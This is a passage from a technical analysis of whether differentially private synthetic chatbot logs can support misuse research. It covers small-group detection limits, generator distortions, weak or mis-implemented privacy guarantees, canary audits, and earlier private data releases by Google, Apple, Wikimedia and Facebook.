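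This is because votes can only favor the best of the candidates that the public model proposes, and a model that has never encountered a creature called Boreling is extremely unlikely to propose correct facts about it. The survey's advice to use private evolution for small datasets therefore doesn't always apply. The method may work for 500 users who misuse the chatbot in familiar ways, but not if they share a trick that the public model doesn't know.

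### Where private text works better

The results are much more encouraging on classification tasks. Liu and colleagues repeated three standard tests to show that the tests are too easy. The last column of the table is based on their results and gives the improvement from private synthetic data at ε = 10 as a share of the improvement from real data. The last two rows use the detailed tables for the larger model.

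| Task | No training | Private synthetic | Real data | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 95.5 | 97.8 | 98.5 | about 75% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94.2 | 95.9 | 97.0 | about 60% |
| Reviewers' scores for scientific papers | 51.3 | 55.4 | 61.9 | about 40% |
| News facts | 14.1 | 19.6 | 70.4 | about 10% |
| Creature facts | 1.1 | 2.9 | 96.4 | about 2% |

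Almost any method would do well on the first two rows, since the untrained model was already right about 95% of the time. In the more informative third row, the synthetic text came from a model smaller than the one trained on it, so the gain can't come from a stronger teacher model. A classifier can use patterns that run through thousands of records, such as the tone of a rejection, and private training preserves these patterns best.

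This supports using private synthetic conversations to study typical topics and styles, and to train or test a classifier for a broad and common kind of misuse, as Google did with its on-device safety classifier. It gives researchers no reason to trust a product name, web address or exact jailbreak wording in a synthetic conversation, even if 200 users mentioned it.

Private synthetic data may also work well for training a model to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues argue that a model can learn the general form of requests and responses without any particular fact from the private data. They did not test this, and the gain would again be in the model's general behavior, which is less useful to someone who wants to know what users did.

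Newer methods try to train the generator on feedback such as votes. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a 2025 version of private evolution in which the developer adjusts the model to prefer whichever of two candidates from the same prompt received more votes. *DP-RFT* (2026) trains a generator under differential privacy using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things out and receiving scores. Such training could lead a generator to write conversations it would rarely have written before. But votes and scores can only reward facts the generator has already produced, so facts that are new to the generator remain hard to capture. Liu and colleagues did not include these methods in their experiments, so testing them on the same benchmark is a natural next step.

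### Short texts and long conversations

The *ContinuousBench* results come from short descriptions and news articles, not conversations, and the questions concern single facts. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work by Tan and others in 2025 tested a small private generator on two chat datasets, Chatbot Arena, which contains chats with language models, and Multi-Session Chat. Ponomareva and colleagues report that this generator, with 140 million parameters, produced text about as good as that of a privately fine-tuned model more than ten times its size. It did so by first sorting the private texts into topics and publishing a noisy count of each topic. But the chat tests measured how well a model trained on the synthetic text predicted the next token in real text. A model can do this well using only the last few words, so a good score doesn't show that the synthetic conversations are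 coherent from one turn to the next.

Length is also an obstacle. Ponomareva and colleagues note that most work on private text is limited to a few hundred tokens, and that private generators tend to write shorter texts than the real ones. A conversation of eight messages can easily be several times that length. With private prediction, each additional message uses more of the privacy budget. With fine-tuning, the developer could split conversations into overlapping pieces, as the survey suggests for long texts, but a piece that starts at the sixth message leaves out what the model refused in the second.

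Misuse researchers often care most about the order of events, such as what a user tries after a refusal. To test whether private synthetic data preserves such sequences, researchers could compare how often users reword a request after a refusal in the real and synthetic conversations. Neither the chat experiments that Liu and colleagues describe nor their own benchmark measured anything like this.

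## What these releases can show about rare misuse

Some safety evidence comes from only a few users, such as the first people to find a new jailbreak. Differential privacy limits what any output reveals about a few users, whether an attacker or a researcher is looking, so the protection also stops researchers from seeing these users. One can therefore argue that differentially private releases are useless for some of the most important safety research. The reasoning is sound, but it leaves open how few users count as "a few" and whether people who misuse a chatbot should have the same protection as everyone else.

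### The smallest group a release can reveal

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether anyone used a certain new jailbreak last month. This is the same task as an attacker's, except that the two possible logs differ by k users instead of one. Under Gaussian DP, where μ measures how far one user can shift the results, k users can shift them by kμ. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of detecting the group is at most Φ(kμ − 2.33). For that to reach 95%,

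kμ ≥ 2.33 + 1.64 = 3.97.

One monthly release in the running example has μ = 0.2, so a group must have at least 20 users to be visible. Over twelve releases μ is 0.69, and six users are enough if the same six are active every month. Six different users each month, 72 in total, would be just as visible.

| Users in the group | Highest detection rate, one release | Highest detection rate, twelve releases with the same users |
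|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 40% |
| 6 | 13% | 97% |
| 8 | 23% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 95% | over 99.9% |

No analysis can beat these rates, and a noisy count of the jailbreak's users achieves them. To detect groups of five in one month, the developer would have to raise μ to 0.79, which requires 16 times the monthly rho. After a year, the best attack on a regular user would then succeed 66% of the time instead of 5.1%, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

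Still, 20 users out of 200,000 is one in 10,000. If researchers could always get that close to the limit, they would miss only very rare misuse.

### Why synthetic text needs much larger groups

The figure of 20 applies when the developer uses the whole privacy budget on one question. If it splits the budget over 100 counts, and one user can affect all of them, the noise in each rises from 5 to 50 and the smallest detectable group grows to 199 users. If the developer instead assigns each user to only one of 1,000 kinds of misuse, a user changes only one count, so the noise in every count can stay at 5. A researcher who searches all 1,000 counts for anything unusual, and accepts a 1% chance of at least one false alarm across the search, can then detect groups of about 30 users or more.

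A text generator has to spread its budget over style, topics, wording and facts all at once. In the news test of *ContinuousBench*, Liu and colleagues saw private synthetic text begin to help at around 600 supporting articles. Their detailed results for the larger model at ε = 10 allow a closer look, if the questions are separated by how many articles contain the answer:

| Articles with the answer | Questions | Correct without training | Correct after training on private text |
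|---|---|---|---|
| 200–399 | 294 | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| 400–599 | 133 | 12.8% | 21.8% |
| 600–799 | 79 | 16.5% | 20.3% |
| 800 or more | 54 | 16.7% | 40.7% |

The gain may start somewhat before 600, but there is almost none below 400. With the same epsilon, a single noisy count could reliably detect a group of three. The comparison is loose because answering a question correctly is harder than detecting a group, but the group sizes differ by more than a factor of 100. The running example's epsilon is also far below 10.

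For a kind of misuse that researchers can already name, the developer should therefore publish a count as well as the text. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) use 1% of the privacy budget to measure the sizes of groups in tables of personal data, and find that this preserves the proportions well. That share would be too small for rare misuse. In the running example, 1% of the monthly rho gives noise of 50, which is tolerable for a count of 500 flagged users but useless for a count of 20. Half the budget gives noise of about 7 and can reveal a group of 29.

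A count also needs a classifier that recognizes the misuse, and the classifier's mistakes can matter more than the privacy noise. If it wrongly flags about 100 users a month, with ordinary random variation around that figure, the smallest group that a count using the full privacy budget can detect rises from 20 users to about 45. Someone also has to think of a category before it can be counted, and researchers wanted conversations partly to find harms that nobody had thought of.

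### How much research depends on small groups

Much misuse research concerns groups far larger than 20. Researchers may want to know which kinds of fraud are most common, or whether a new safeguard reduced them. For the 500 flagged users, privacy noise adds an error of 5 to the monthly count. If each user independently had a small chance of being flagged, the count would already vary by about 22 from month to month, so the privacy noise would hardly matter. Ignoring that natural variation, two noisy monthly counts are enough to detect a change of 29 users, or about 6%.

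For misuse that spreads, the main drawback is late detection. Suppose five people use a new trick in January and the number doubles every month. A count with the full privacy budget would probably detect the trick in March, when 20 people use it. If synthetic text needed 600 users to show the trick, it would not do so until August.

The argument is much stronger for misuse that is severe and doesn't spread. One person who gets real help with a biological weapon matters more than thousands who write spam, but outside researchers can't reliably tell from any private release that this person exists. The developer can look for such cases in its own raw logs.

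### Giving misusers less protection

People who misuse a chatbot may have a weaker claim to privacy. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) develop this idea in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* for searches of social networks, such as searches for terrorists or carriers of an infectious disease. They divide the population into protected and targeted people. Two networks are neighbours only if they differ in the contacts of one protected person, so the algorithm may reveal anything about links between targeted people.

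The model assumes that a costly investigation, such as a background check or a medical test, can establish which group a person belongs to. A misuse classifier provides much weaker evidence of group membership, because it has access to the text but not the user's intent.

*One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) gives a definition that a developer could apply to flagged users. A policy marks each record as sensitive or non-sensitive, and the usual differential privacy inequality has to hold only when a sensitive record is replaced by another record. The simplest algorithm withholds every sensitive record and publishes each non-sensitive one, unaltered, with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is 63% at ε = 1 and 9.5% at ε = 0.1.

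Publishing all the non-sensitive records can expose the sensitive ones by their absence. Doudalis and colleagues give the example of a building that publishes people's locations unless they are in the smokers' lounge. If Bob's location is missing, he must be in the lounge. Randomly omitting some non-sensitive records leaves another explanation for a missing record. This danger is smaller for misuse logs, since a missing record would mostly suggest that the user had not been flagged.

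If the developer marked only flagged users as non-sensitive, researchers would see the real conversations of about 316 of the 500 flagged users at ε = 1. For a group of three flagged users, there would be a 95% chance that at least one appeared. An estimate of the total number of flagged users from this sample would have an error of about 17, so a noisy count would be better for that purpose.

People the classifier flags by mistake lose privacy protection. Suppose it wrongly flags one innocent user in 2,000 each month, or 100 of the 500 users it flags. The first release would then contain the unaltered conversations of about 63 innocent people. The problem grows over a series of releases because, as Doudalis and colleagues prove, the combined guarantee covers only records that every release treated as sensitive. With one record per user, a single wrong flag in twelve months removes that user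 from the guarantee for the series, although each of the other eleven releases still limits what it reveals on its own. If the errors are independent, this happens to about 1,200 innocent users in a year. Correct flags can also expose bystanders, since a scammer's conversations may contain the victims' names and account details.

Another approach removes protection from parts of the text instead of from people. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) defines secret protection, which limits an attacker's chance of reconstructing a listed secret. If the attacker could guess the secret with probability p before seeing the output, the chance of guessing it from the output must be at most r. A developer could list personal details as secrets but leave out jailbreak wording, so researchers could see that wording more clearly.

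In *Secret-Protected Evolution for Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built this into private evolution. They first generated medical abstracts, treating a selection of ordinary words as secrets. With r limited to twice p, a small model trained on the output of standard private evolution predicted 24.9% of next words correctly, compared with 29.7% without privacy. With secret protection, accuracy was 29.2%. They then treated 36 types of personal information in Yelp reviews as secrets. Many reviews contained at least one, and the advantage over the standard method mostly shrank to a point or two. On one score, secret protection did almost five points worse.

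Chat logs resemble the Yelp case, since personal information appears in about a third of the messages that Zaman and Garimella collected. The definition also fits the problem badly because it treats the existence of a secret, and the list of records that contain it, as public. When someone tells a chatbot about an illness, the fact that they mentioned one is already sensitive. Ganesh and colleagues intended the definition for a company that trains a model on its own data, such as a trading firm's code, and say that users' data need stronger protection. They also consider identifying the secrets perhaps the hardest part. The guarantee doesn't cover a detail that the developer forgets to list, and redaction has the same weakness.

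### How generators distort small groups

Synthetic data can also misrepresent the groups that do appear in it. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) compared three private generators, mostly on tables of personal data. One, PrivBayes, made small groups larger relative to big ones, and the effect grew as epsilon fell. Another, PATE-GAN, usually made small groups smaller. If fraud made up 2% of a synthetic dataset, a researcher could not tell the true share without knowing how the generator behaves.

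PrivBayes probably inflates small groups because it replaces negative noisy counts with zero. Suppose a category has no users and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Half the time the noisy count is negative and becomes zero, but the positive errors remain, so the average published count is about 2. Across 1,000 empty categories, the synthetic data would contain about 2,000 users who don't exist.

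PATE-GAN produced no eights at all when Ganev and colleagues reduced the number of handwritten eights in a set of digits to a tenth of the largest class. The same happened without differential privacy, so the generator itself caused the failure. At small epsilons, PATE-GAN also exaggerated the correlation between belonging to a group and the outcome that a classifier was supposed to predict. In misuse data, this kind of error could make people from one country appear responsible for most of a certain type of fraud.

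These generators are old and none of them generates conversations, but Andrey and colleagues explain why the problem is more general. A small group gives the generator fewer examples, and the same noise is larger relative to the group's numbers. If the group also follows more complicated patterns than the majority, a simple model may fail to represent them even with unlimited data. They caution that nobody can predict in general whether privacy noise will widen or narrow the differences in quality between groups.

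They also tested training a separate generator for each group. This adds no privacy loss, because the groups don't overlap, and it lets each generator learn its own group's patterns. But each generator then has less data, so the noise distorts its output more, and 500 flagged users are too few to fine-tune a text generator.

### Incidents that may never have happened

A generator can also invent incidents. In one sample from Liu and colleagues, private evolution with a small model produced a news item about a company called Lumina Plans that was going to make Pleistocene-themed souvenirs in Denver from October 27, 2025. Despite these specific details, the item appears to be pure invention. A stronger model would probably write more believable inventions.

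A monthly release might contain a detailed conversation about sabotaging a water supply. A real user may have written something like it, the public model may have invented it, or the generator may have combined two harmless conversations. The privacy guarantee prevents researchers from determining whether a single user was the source. At ε = 1.07, ignoring delta, the conversation would have been at least a third as likely to appear if that user had never used the chatbot. A researcher who initially put the chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 should therefore raise it to at most about 3 in 100. Asking the developer whether the conversation is real doesn't avoid the problem, because a truthful answer would be a new release about one person. The developer could publish a noisy count of users with similar conversations, but this again needs about 20 such users.

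The absence of such a conversation also does not show that no one had one. If eight of the 200,000 users attempted the sabotage, and all users were equally active, even a perfect generator would produce an average of only 0.08 such conversations in a sample of 2,000. A real generator may have failed to learn the pattern, or its safety training may keep it from writing about sabotage. A noisy count of these users gives firmer evidence. If the published count is zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than nine users attempted the sabotage.

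## Where the stated guarantee does not cover the real risk

When private releases show researchers so little, the developer has a reason to weaken their protection, and readers may not be able to tell from the published epsilon that it has done so. A stated guarantee can mislead even if nobody is dishonest. The theorem may be true but allow a lot of leakage, it may depend on assumptions that are false for these logs, or the software may not do what the theorem describes.

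### When a true guarantee promises little

Ponomareva and colleagues call a guarantee with an epsilon above 10 vacuous on its own. For an epsilon between 1 and 10, they strongly encourage extra measures, such as removing personal details beforehand and testing the result with attacks. *DP-fy your DATA*, a Google Research tutorial by Vassilvitskii, Ponomareva and colleagues, gives 1 to 10 as the typical range in industry. At epsilon = 10, a tester who initially sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is in the data could end up 96% sure. At epsilon = 1, the same tester could reach only about 0.3%.

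The choice of delta can also undermine a guarantee, especially in a small population. Suppose the developer trains a separate generator on the 500 flagged users and sets delta to 10^-2. A procedure that publishes each user's entire log with probability delta satisfies the definition, but it would expose an average of five of the 500 users in each release, and about 57 over a year if the same people stayed flagged. The usual formula, 1/n^1.1, gives a delta of about 10^-3 for 500 users, and the chance of exposing at least one of them in a given release would still be around 40%. With delta = 10^-6, that chance would be 0.05%. For small groups, the developer therefore needs a much smaller delta than the formula gives.

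Unlike Gaussian noise, other procedures can fail in this way. If the developer lists every type of scam whose noisy count passes a threshold, for example, delta can be the actual probability that the list includes a scam only one user has tried. The developer also gains little from a large delta. At an epsilon of 1.07, raising delta from 10^-6 to 10^-2 reduces the Gaussian noise in the count of flagged users only from 5 to 3.

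The usual defence of weak privacy parameters is that real attacks tend to achieve much less than the theorem allows. In their survey, Ponomareva and colleagues explain that this is because the proof for private training assumes the worst possible pair of datasets and an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model, and ignores some sources of randomness. An attacker who has only the synthetic text is in a much weaker position. But the survey also describes recent work in which models with the same epsilon and delta leaked very different amounts, depending on settings such as batch size and learning rate. A developer therefore can't assume that a model leaks little because someone else's model with the same epsilon did.

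### Steps that the proof leaves out

**The base model may have already seen the logs.** Suppose a developer trains its chatbot on user conversations without differential privacy, then privately fine-tunes the same model on those conversations to make a generator. The proof for DP-SGD assumes that training starts from the same parameters whether or not a user's data is included. Here, removing a user would also have changed the starting parameters, and the noise doesn't hide that change. If the developer ran no private training steps, its accounting would give an epsilon of zero, yet the model could still reproduce a message it had memorized earlier. Private evolution has the same weakness, because noise is added to the votes on candidate texts but doesn't protect what the model writes in those candidates.

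Adding noise later can't fix this. The developer needs a base model trained without these users' conversations, or one trained on them with differential privacy. In the second case, the developer adds the privacy loss from that training to the total. A model trained before the series began may still be unsafe, because someone with a chronic illness may have mentioned it in earlier conversations too.

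**Settings and drafts chosen with the real logs.** According to the survey, the guarantee for a synthetic dataset covers one run of the procedure but not the runs a developer uses for tuning. Suppose a developer draws twenty noisy counts of flagged users, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5, and publishes the one closest to the true count. Rounding it to a whole number gives the exact count about four times out of five. Each draft satisfied rho = 0.02, but the developer used the true count to choose among them, so the choice was not post-processing and the published count does not keep that guarantee.

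Counting the privacy loss from all twenty drafts would raise rho to 0.4 and epsilon to 5.1, but would still not cover the choice among them. The developer also has to make that choice privately, or tune on public data. A method with less privacy loss is to run the private procedure a random number of times and publish only the best result. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar showed in 2019 that for pure guarantees this at most triples epsilon, however many runs there are, if the score used to compare the runs is also private.

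Filtering or clustering the raw logs can undermine the stated guarantee. A filter that judges each user's data separately, by a fixed rule, adds no privacy loss. But if a filter deletes near-duplicates, removing one user may bring back another user's conversation, so one person can change more of the data than the proof allows for. If a cluster made from the raw logs exists only because of one user's conversations, adding noise to the cluster's size doesn't hide its label. To avoid this, the developer can take its categories from public data or earlier differentially private releases, or use part of the privacy budget on a differentially private clustering method.

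An employee who checks a draft release against the logs may find a synthetic conversation that closely resembles a real one and delete it to protect the user. But the privacy guarantee doesn't cover a deletion that depends on the logs, and the missing conversation can hint that a real one resembled it. Withholding a whole month's release for the same reason would also hint at a match. Deletions based on the draft alone don't weaken the guarantee, so the reviewers should be people without access to the logs. The survey recommends avoiding human access to raw data wherever possible and running only reviewed code on it.

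**Other reports from the same logs.** If the developer also publishes exact figures, such as 500 flagged users in total and 499 outside Malta, anyone can work out that it flagged exactly one user in Malta. The guarantee for the synthetic data still holds, but the privacy loss from exact figures has no limit, so the composition theorems can't bound the cumulative loss. The developer would have to add noise to the other figures and count them against the same privacy budget, or state that its guarantee covers only the synthetic series. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest recording which datasets went into each output and how, though they think a guarantee for every use of a company's data may not be practical yet.

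### Secrets that several people share or one person repeats

Differential privacy compares the logs with and without one user, so it isn't guaranteed to hide what other users' conversations reveal about that user. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected in 2011 that when people's records depend on each other, deleting one person's record may leave plenty of evidence about that person.

Suppose ten colleagues ask the chatbot what to do about their employer's secret plan to close their office. In the running example, the best attack on a noisy count of such users would detect this group 37% of the time in one month, at a 1% false-alarm rate. If all ten kept asking for a year, the attack would almost always succeed. Anyone who learns of the plan can infer that an eleventh colleague is about to lose their job, even if that colleague has never used the chatbot.

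The usual reply is that learning about a population doesn't violate anyone's privacy. Cynthia Dwork, Mark Bun and eight other researchers make this case in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), a response to a paper about the US census. Medical studies showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that a particular man smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. The studies did not violate his privacy, because the conclusion doesn't depend on his data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) likewise objects to judging privacy by comparing what an attacker knows before and after a release, since any scientific finding would then count as a violation.

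In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang study how much someone can infer about one person's private information from other people's records, even when every published answer satisfies differential privacy.

The reply is convincing for patterns that hold across thousands of people. It is much weaker for ten colleagues who share a secret, because their secret is not a scientific finding. Differential privacy distinguishes the two cases only by the size of the group. A developer could protect the colleagues by treating all accounts from one company as a single privacy unit, but private fine-tuning would then need data from tens of thousands of companies.

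Repetition by one user is easier to handle. Cao, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations*, ask how much a whole series reveals about a single time step when a person's data change in predictable ways. If each release has a pure epsilon of ε, the answer for T releases lies between ε and Tε. One of their examples fits a chronic illness. Someone who is well now was certainly well a month ago, while someone who is ill now was already ill with a probability of 80%. By their method, the leak about the current month, α_t, is

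α_t = ε + ln(0.8 · e^(α_(t−1)) + 0.2), starting from α_1 = ε.

The leak levels off at about 0.65 when ε = 0.1, but at ε = 1 it keeps growing and reaches 9.7 after twelve months. Later releases can also add to the leak about earlier months, so a guarantee for January alone may weaken after January's data are public.

However, Cao and colleagues also prove that the user-level total is Tε with or without these correlations. A developer therefore accounts for the repetition if it reports the cumulative loss for a user active all year, but not if it reports only the monthly figure.

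### When the software does something else

The most common known mismatch is in how the software picks training batches. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each user enters each batch independently. Most software instead shuffles the data and works through it in fixed-size batches, because this is faster. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes that developers often shuffle but report the guarantee for Poisson sampling. With shuffling, each user appears exactly once per pass through the data, so the batches are not independent and the calculation doesn't apply.

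Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Scalable DP-SGD* that the difference can be substantial over several passes. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the true epsilon can be up to four times the reported one, especially with little noise and short training.

In the earlier fine-tuning example, noise of σ = 1.1 gave an epsilon of 1.07 with Poisson sampling. If the developer shuffles the data instead, each user appears in at most eight batches. With an analysis that doesn't use the randomness of the batches, the developer can prove only a rho of 3.3 and an epsilon of about 17. The true epsilon may be much lower, but to prove 1.07 this way, the developer would have to raise σ to about 14. It could instead implement Poisson sampling, which Chua and colleagues show how to do at scale by spreading the computation over many machines. It could also use DP-FTRL, a training method that adds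 correlated noise and doesn't rely on random batches for its guarantee.

Other faults let one user affect more of the training than the clipping limit allows. To save computing time, software often packs several short conversations into one training example. If the model can use one conversation while processing another, removing one user changes another user's gradient. Some large models send each token to one of several specialized parts and cap how many tokens each part accepts, so one user's text can displace another's. The survey recommends avoiding these caps, and turning packing off when using standard private training software.

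Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so adding noise to even a single number can break the guarantee. With noise added, true counts of 499 and 500 can produce sets of possible results that differ slightly in their last digits. A published value such as 503.2718… might then be possible from one count but not the other, which makes the probability ratio infinite. Ilya Mironov demonstrated this for Laplace noise in 2012. For counts, the developer can avoid the problem by drawing whole-number noise with exact arithmetic, as the US Census Bureau did for its 2020 data. Such errors are probably much harder to exploit through synthetic text, which doesn't show the noisy numbers directly.

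### Testing with planted conversations

A developer can look for faults by attacking its own release. It writes artificial records, called canaries, and adds a random half of them to the real data. After generating the synthetic text, it checks whether an attacker can tell which canaries were added. The survey recommends that tests of a user-level guarantee repeat each canary at least as often as the contribution bound permits, since a real user could repeat a secret that often.

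Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Canary's Echo* on about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews and 120,000 news articles. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model without differential privacy and had it write as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. They used 1,000 canaries, and each one included in the training data appeared there twelve times. The best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and checked whether the pairs in a canary were more common than expected. They compared this with an attack that had access to the model itself.

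An attack's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to an included canary than to an excluded one, so 0.5 means guessing. The attack that used only the synthetic text had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.74, depending on the dataset and type of canary. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it found 4–10% of the included canaries, while the attack on the model found 15% in one case and 94–99% in the others. Releasing text instead of the model reduced the leak considerably but did not remove it. In these experiments, a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the text as through the model.

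The attack on the text did not depend on long copied passages. For the canary it identified most confidently, the longest match with any synthetic text was 52 of 296 characters. A developer that deletes near-copies would leave most of the signal the attack uses.

The choice of canary can make a leaky generator look safe. Strings of improbable words are the easiest to detect in the model, but a generator rarely writes anything like them, so the accuracy of an attack on the text drops toward chance. Meeus and colleagues got better results from canaries that began like ordinary text and continued with unusual words. On film reviews, these mixed canaries reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for fully artificial canaries and 0.74 for fully natural ones. The natural ones were easier to detect than the mixed ones at a 1% false-alarm rate, so it makes sense to use several types. An attack that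 counts word pairs may also miss a secret that the generator has paraphrased.

Canaries test only the parts of the process they pass through. If the developer adds them during fine-tuning, they can't show whether the base model had already memorized real conversations. One common attack hides this memorization because it measures only how much fine-tuning raised a text's probability.

The number of canaries also limits what an audit can show. With 500 canaries included and 500 excluded, even an attack that classified them all correctly would show only that epsilon is at least about 5, at 95% confidence. Small leaks are hard to detect too. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the running example allows an attack to find 1.7% of included users. That is about eight of the 500 included canaries, compared with five by random guessing.

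### Why one passed audit does not certify a series

Suppose an attack finds ten of the 500 included canaries in January's release and wrongly picks five of the 500 excluded ones. The difference could easily be chance, so the release would pass. But if the detection rate really is 2% and every month leaks independently by the same amount, twelve separate audits could all miss the leak. An attacker who combines the twelve releases would find about 8% of the users present all year, assuming Gaussian-like evidence.

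February's release also comes from new data and perhaps a new generator, so January's result is weak evidence about its privacy. Even releasing more text from January's generator may require another test. Meeus and colleagues found that their word-pair attack improved with more synthetic text, although the proven limit on privacy loss would stay the same for a correctly implemented private generator. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise auditing each new batch and accounting for the cumulative leak. A developer that audits the generator rather than its output can produce more text without another audit until it trains the generator further.

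A better test of a monthly series would use artificial users, called canaries, who return every month and repeat the same secret. The auditor would attack all the releases together, as a real attacker could. The developer could run a parallel series with the canaries and publish only the series without them, to keep invented misuse out of the researchers' data. Running both series would roughly double the computation, and the audit would have to start in the first month because the developer can't add canaries to releases it has already published.

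## Earlier repeated releases, and other ways to give researchers access

No AI developer appears to publish synthetic conversations month after month, so the nearest evidence comes from organizations that have released other kinds of data with privacy guarantees. The stated guarantees mostly cover a day or a single action, and give little indication of how much privacy a regular user loses over several years.

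### Google's synthetic browsing interests

The closest precedent is the synthetic dataset that Google built for outside researchers from its Topics API, a Chrome feature for advertising. Each week, the browser sorted the websites a person visited into 469 topics and kept the top five. A website could request one of them. Researchers wanted to know how easily someone could use these topics to recognize the same person on two websites. Academic studies had data on only about 100 to 2,000 people, and their estimates sometimes differed by orders of magnitude.

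Dick and colleagues counted how many users had each pair of topics in the same week or in consecutive weeks, which gave about 329,000 statistics. They added Gaussian noise, fitted a model to the noisy statistics and sampled artificial users from it. The guarantee protects everything a user contributed in the two weeks of data, at a total epsilon of ln 3 (about 1.10) and a delta of 10^-15. Gaussian noise that meets those parameters has a rho of at most about 0.011, roughly half the running example's monthly loss.

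The synthetic data worked well for their intended purpose. Two known attacks re-identified fewer than 1% of users in both the real and the synthetic data, and each attack's success rate on the synthetic data was within one standard deviation of its rate on the real data.

A chatbot developer would find this hard to repeat. Google had data on more than 100 million users, so the average pair of topics occurred together for at least 9,000 users in a week, while the noise was probably below 100. With 200,000 users, the average pair would occur together for only 18, and the same noise would hide that count.

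Google published the dataset only once, so privacy losses did not add up across releases. The model assumes that interests and the shifts between them follow the same pattern every week, which held closely over the four weeks that Dick and colleagues checked. Under that assumption, two weeks of data are enough to generate artificial histories of any length. The assumption would not suit misuse, which changes from month to month.

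### Apple, Wikimedia and Facebook

Apple has used differential privacy since 2016 to learn which emojis and new words people type. Each device adds noise before it sends anything. Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined the software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). They found an epsilon of 1 or 2 for each item sent, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 per day across four uses, or 480 over a month. Even 16 is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Apple had not stated a total. It disputed the analysis, arguing in part that it doesn't link the different kinds of data a person sends. Such a promise can help only while one company holds the data, because anyone can combine public releases.

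Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has published daily differentially private counts of page views by country since 2023. It doesn't track readers, so each reader's own browser marks up to ten different pages a day for counting. The guarantee covers those ten views at a rho of 0.015, and Wikimedia leaves out pages whose noisy count is below 90. This gives researchers figures for small countries and languages that would otherwise be too revealing to publish. The stated guarantee is for one day, and for someone who reads ten pages every day, rho could reach about 5.5 in a year. At that level, an attacker who knows which pages to look for could detect up to 84% of such readers at a 1% false-alarm rate.

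Facebook's URLs dataset gave academics noisy data on how users viewed, clicked and shared about 38 million web addresses, broken down by month, country, age and gender. Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues documented it in *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (2020). The noise hides any single action. For 99% of users, it also hides all their actions of one type, at an epsilon of 0.45 and a delta of 10^-5. Later updates added more months of data, so a regular user's total number of actions in the dataset grows with each update.

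Researchers had complained even before they received the data, which Facebook and its academic partners announced in spring 2018 and delivered in February 2020. They still had to apply for access, even though the data had noise added. Evans and King then showed that ordinary regressions on the noisy figures give biased answers, and published a method for correcting the bias. In 2021 Facebook admitted a more serious fault, unrelated to privacy. It had left out about half of US users because it could not infer their political leaning. An Italian researcher noticed only because the figures disagreed with another Facebook report.

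| Release | Privacy unit | Stated loss | Schedule | Total over time stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Topics data | User, over two weeks | ε = 1.10 | Once | Yes, for the single release |
| Apple's usage data | One item sent | ε = 1 or 2 | Daily | No |
| Wikimedia's page views | Up to ten views in a day | rho = 0.015 | Daily | No |
| Facebook's URLs data | One action | ε = 0.45 per type of action, for 99% of users | Occasional updates | Only for the period covered |

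### Summaries in place of conversations

A developer could also publish descriptions of what people use a chatbot for, without releasing any conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, produces such descriptions. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, discards small groups, and has the model describe the rest. The model then rates how well the result protects privacy. Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, and its creators wrote that its "rich textual descriptions" make such guarantees difficult to apply.

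*Urania* replaces these protections with a theorem, using the following steps:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation, and the system converts the summary into a list of numbers.
2. A differentially private clustering algorithm publishes the centers of the groups. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest center and skips groups whose noisy size is too small.
3. For a sample of conversations in each group, the model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list.
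4. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and the model writes a description from the most common keywords alone.

The guarantee still covers the description written in the last step, because the model that writes it is given no conversations. But the description can be very vague. For a chat in which someone asked whether the assistant speaks Russian, the non-private system produced "Russian Language Support and Communication", while the private one produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

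The test used a public collection of a million chats and compared the results with those of a simplified version of Clio. The table shows how many of the simplified version's topics also appeared in the results. Each epsilon bounds the privacy loss for one conversation and includes 1 for the noisy group sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

| Total epsilon | Topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No privacy noise | 91% |
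| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting has an epsilon of 5, at which the guarantee hardly limits an attacker. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, mainly because the private clustering put many centers where there were few conversations. A language model that compared the two sets of descriptions chose the private ones 62–70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of quality because both sets averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 on another test.

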